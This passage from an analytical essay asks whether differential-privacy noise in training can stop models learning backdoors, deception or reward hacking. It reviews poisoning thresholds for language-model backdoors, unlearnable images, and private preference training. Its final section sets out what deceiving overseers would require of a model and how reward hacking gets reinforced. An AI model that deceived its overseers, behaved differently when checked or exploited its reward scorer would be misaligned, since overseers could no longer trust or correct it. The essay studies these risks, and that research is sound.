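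That calculation assumes full-length gradients that always point in the same direction, and the text-classification results suggest that DP-SGD can work better than such estimates predict. Souly and colleagues didn't train with privacy noise, so their work doesn't show whether that noise would have stopped the attack.

An attacker sometimes needs more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a hidden behaviour in Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights, during fine-tuning. In 161 runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it often did from about 1,000. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted behaviours in models that carry out tasks. Poisoning 0.0005% of a 100-billion-token dataset had almost no effect, and the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the last stage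 of training. If the 0.0005% is a share of tokens, the attacker planted about 500,000 of them, slightly more than in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and more complicated ones seem to need more examples.

Souly et al. and *SilentCall* both found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. So although more clean data helps private training hide a single record, it doesn't give a model similar protection against poisoning.

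### Images designed to be unlearnable

Noise can go into the data instead of the gradients. People who don't want companies to train on their photographs can alter them slightly before posting. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes changes that are invisible to people but leave a model with almost nothing to learn.

Adding a different random change to each image didn't stop the network learning the content, because it averaged the changes out. Giving every image in a class the same random pattern worked, but only if training ran long enough, because the network learned some real content before it switched to the pattern. Huang and colleagues therefore designed the changes to make the training loss on each image as small as possible, so that the network could get each answer right from the alteration without learning much from the rest of the image. A network trained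 on CIFAR-10 images altered this way was 16% to 20% accurate on clean images, compared with 95% after ordinary training and 10% from guessing.

The protection applies only to the altered images. With 80% of the training set altered, the network reached about 87% accuracy, only slightly above the 84% it reached when trained on the clean 20% alone. In a face-recognition test with 50 protected people among more than 10,000, the model recognised the protected people 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time. But a model that compares two faces still worked well on the protected people, because it had learned from everyone else's pictures how to tell faces apart.

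Anyone who trains on the images can also try to undo the protection, and the owner can't revise a photograph after others have copied it. The main countermeasure is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to be as misleading as possible, so that it learns to ignore small changes. This restored accuracy to 79% in Huang and colleagues' own tests. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced alterations meant to survive adversarial training, but according to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), these fail once the training allows for changes more than half as large as the protective ones. With the newer design in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), adversarial training still reached 74.5% accuracy, about 21 points below training on clean data.

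These countermeasures have drawbacks. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) notes that changing the training procedure takes a lot of computation and can reduce accuracy on clean images, while cleaning the images with a generative model requires additional data.

Starting from a pretrained network weakens the protection without any such effort. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, compared networks with random starting weights to pretrained ones. With Huang and colleagues' method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16% for the random network and 62% for the pretrained one. With another method, it rose from 11% to 83%, nearly the 84% that the same pretrained network reached on unaltered images. As Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, the protection steadily returned.

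Their own method pairs each alteration with a wrong label when designing it, and it limited a pretrained network to 14% accuracy. Heavy JPEG compression restored accuracy to 68% but visibly damaged the pictures. Earlier designs did not last, so this one may not either.

Model developers can't easily use this method on their own training data, because they would have to know which examples teach the unwanted behaviour. If they knew that, they could delete those examples instead.

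### Preference training under differential privacy

Developers also train language models on people's preferences between answers. Usually a reward model first learns to predict which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The preference data can be sensitive, since a prompt may describe somebody's illness.

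Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, applied DP-SGD to every stage of training. They split the data so that each person contributed to only one stage, which let each stage use the full ε. They tested this by training GPT-2 models to complete film reviews in a positive tone, with an existing classifier providing the reward. Training without privacy raised the average reward by 3.4 to 3.8 points, depending on the model. The table shows how much of that gain private training achieved.

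| Privacy level | GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 8 | 97% | 88% | 101% |
| ε = 4 | 97% | 89% | 101% |
| ε = 2 | 92% | 83% | 71% |
| ε = 1 | 76% | 81% | 30% |

Moderate privacy therefore cost little, but the largest model lost most of its gain at the strictest setting.

The privacy noise protected individual reviews, but the models still learned to use a positive tone because they were rewarded for it on every review. They would presumably have learned to exploit a flaw in the classifier in the same way, because the flaw would have affected the reward on many reviews.

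Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, point out that much earlier work hides only which answer a person preferred and leaves the prompt and both answers exposed. They protect the whole record but add noise only while training the reward model. The reward model then picks the best of several answers from an existing language model whose weights don't change. In their experiments with Gemma-2B-IT, a two-billion-weight model, this gave better results than earlier private methods at every ε tested. The system can only give answers that the existing model already produces, and this would be true even without the noise.

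Better optimisers also reduce how much quality is lost to noise. In *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) use a private version of AdamW and report up to 15% better alignment quality than existing private methods for ε between 2 and 5. They measured quality by a reward model's average score, as Wu and colleagues did with their classifier. Such a score can't show whether a model has learned to exploit the scorer, because exploiting it also raises the score.

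### The argument about deception and reward hacking

None of these tests of added noise measured reward hacking (where a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend), traits that pass from one model to another through training data, or fine-tuning that makes a model harmful. The case that noise could prevent such behaviour therefore rests on an analogy with parities and planted records. The analogy holds only if the behaviour has no useful partial version, is absent from the starting model, and is supported by few examples.

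Elaborate deception might be useless to a model unless it is complete. To deceive its overseers, a model must have something to hide, recognise when they are checking, and behave differently at those moments. If any of these is missing, the attempt may gain it nothing or get caught. The earlier task of judging the parity of three sloping lines is similar in this way.

However, the component abilities are useful separately, so ordinary training can build them one at a time, much as labels for intermediate steps make a parity easy to learn. For example, predicting what a reader believes helps a model explain things. Reward hacking fits the premise even less well, because a coding model that fakes one test in ten gains a tenth of the reward, and a slightly more flattering answer can earn a slightly higher score.

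In reinforcement learning, it matters a great deal whether the behaviour is absent at the start, because a model can only learn from what it tries. Suppose a single number θ controls the probability p of the behaviour, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the behaviour earns a reward of 1 while the alternative earns 0. The population gradient of the reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p). If p is one in a billion, the gradient is about 10⁻⁹, and added noise of 0.001 per step is a million times as strong. Learning takes about (noise/signal)² steps, so a constant signal of that size would need about a trillion steps to emerge. If p is 1%, the signal is about ten times as strong as the noise from the first step.

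Language models probably start much nearer the second case for many kinds of deception, because their training text includes countless stories, news reports and arguments in which people lie or game a target. Filtering that text carefully could lower p, and a strategy that depends on some quirk of the training software may be new to the model. But pretraining can undo a lot of protection. Unlearnable images that nearly stopped a network with random weights from learning often failed to stop one that already had useful features.

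The third premise holds best when an outsider plants a few records, as in the test with 67 poisoned texts. A scoring flaw that only one rare training task exposes might be a similar case. But most flaws in a reward model affect many prompts. Once a trick earns a high score, reinforcement learning makes the model use it more often, including on other prompts, and each success reinforces it further. Limiting the influence of any one prompt therefore does little to stop the model from learning the trick.

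Even if all three premises hold, noise may add little, because a model trained without it would probably not learn such a behaviour either. Noise makes a difference only when the signal is strong enough for the model to learn the behaviour without noise but too weak for it to learn with noise, and the model then also fails to learn any useful skill with an equally weak signal.

The noise might even favour the unwanted behaviour. Exploiting a flaw is often simpler than doing the task properly, and noise hides weak, complicated signals before strong, simple ones. Razmi and colleagues may have seen this when they combined strong noise, a small cap and a low learning rate. The backdoor survived in a model that had otherwise learned little. They suspect the model could hardly learn what normal images look like but still picked up the repeated, conspicuous trigger.
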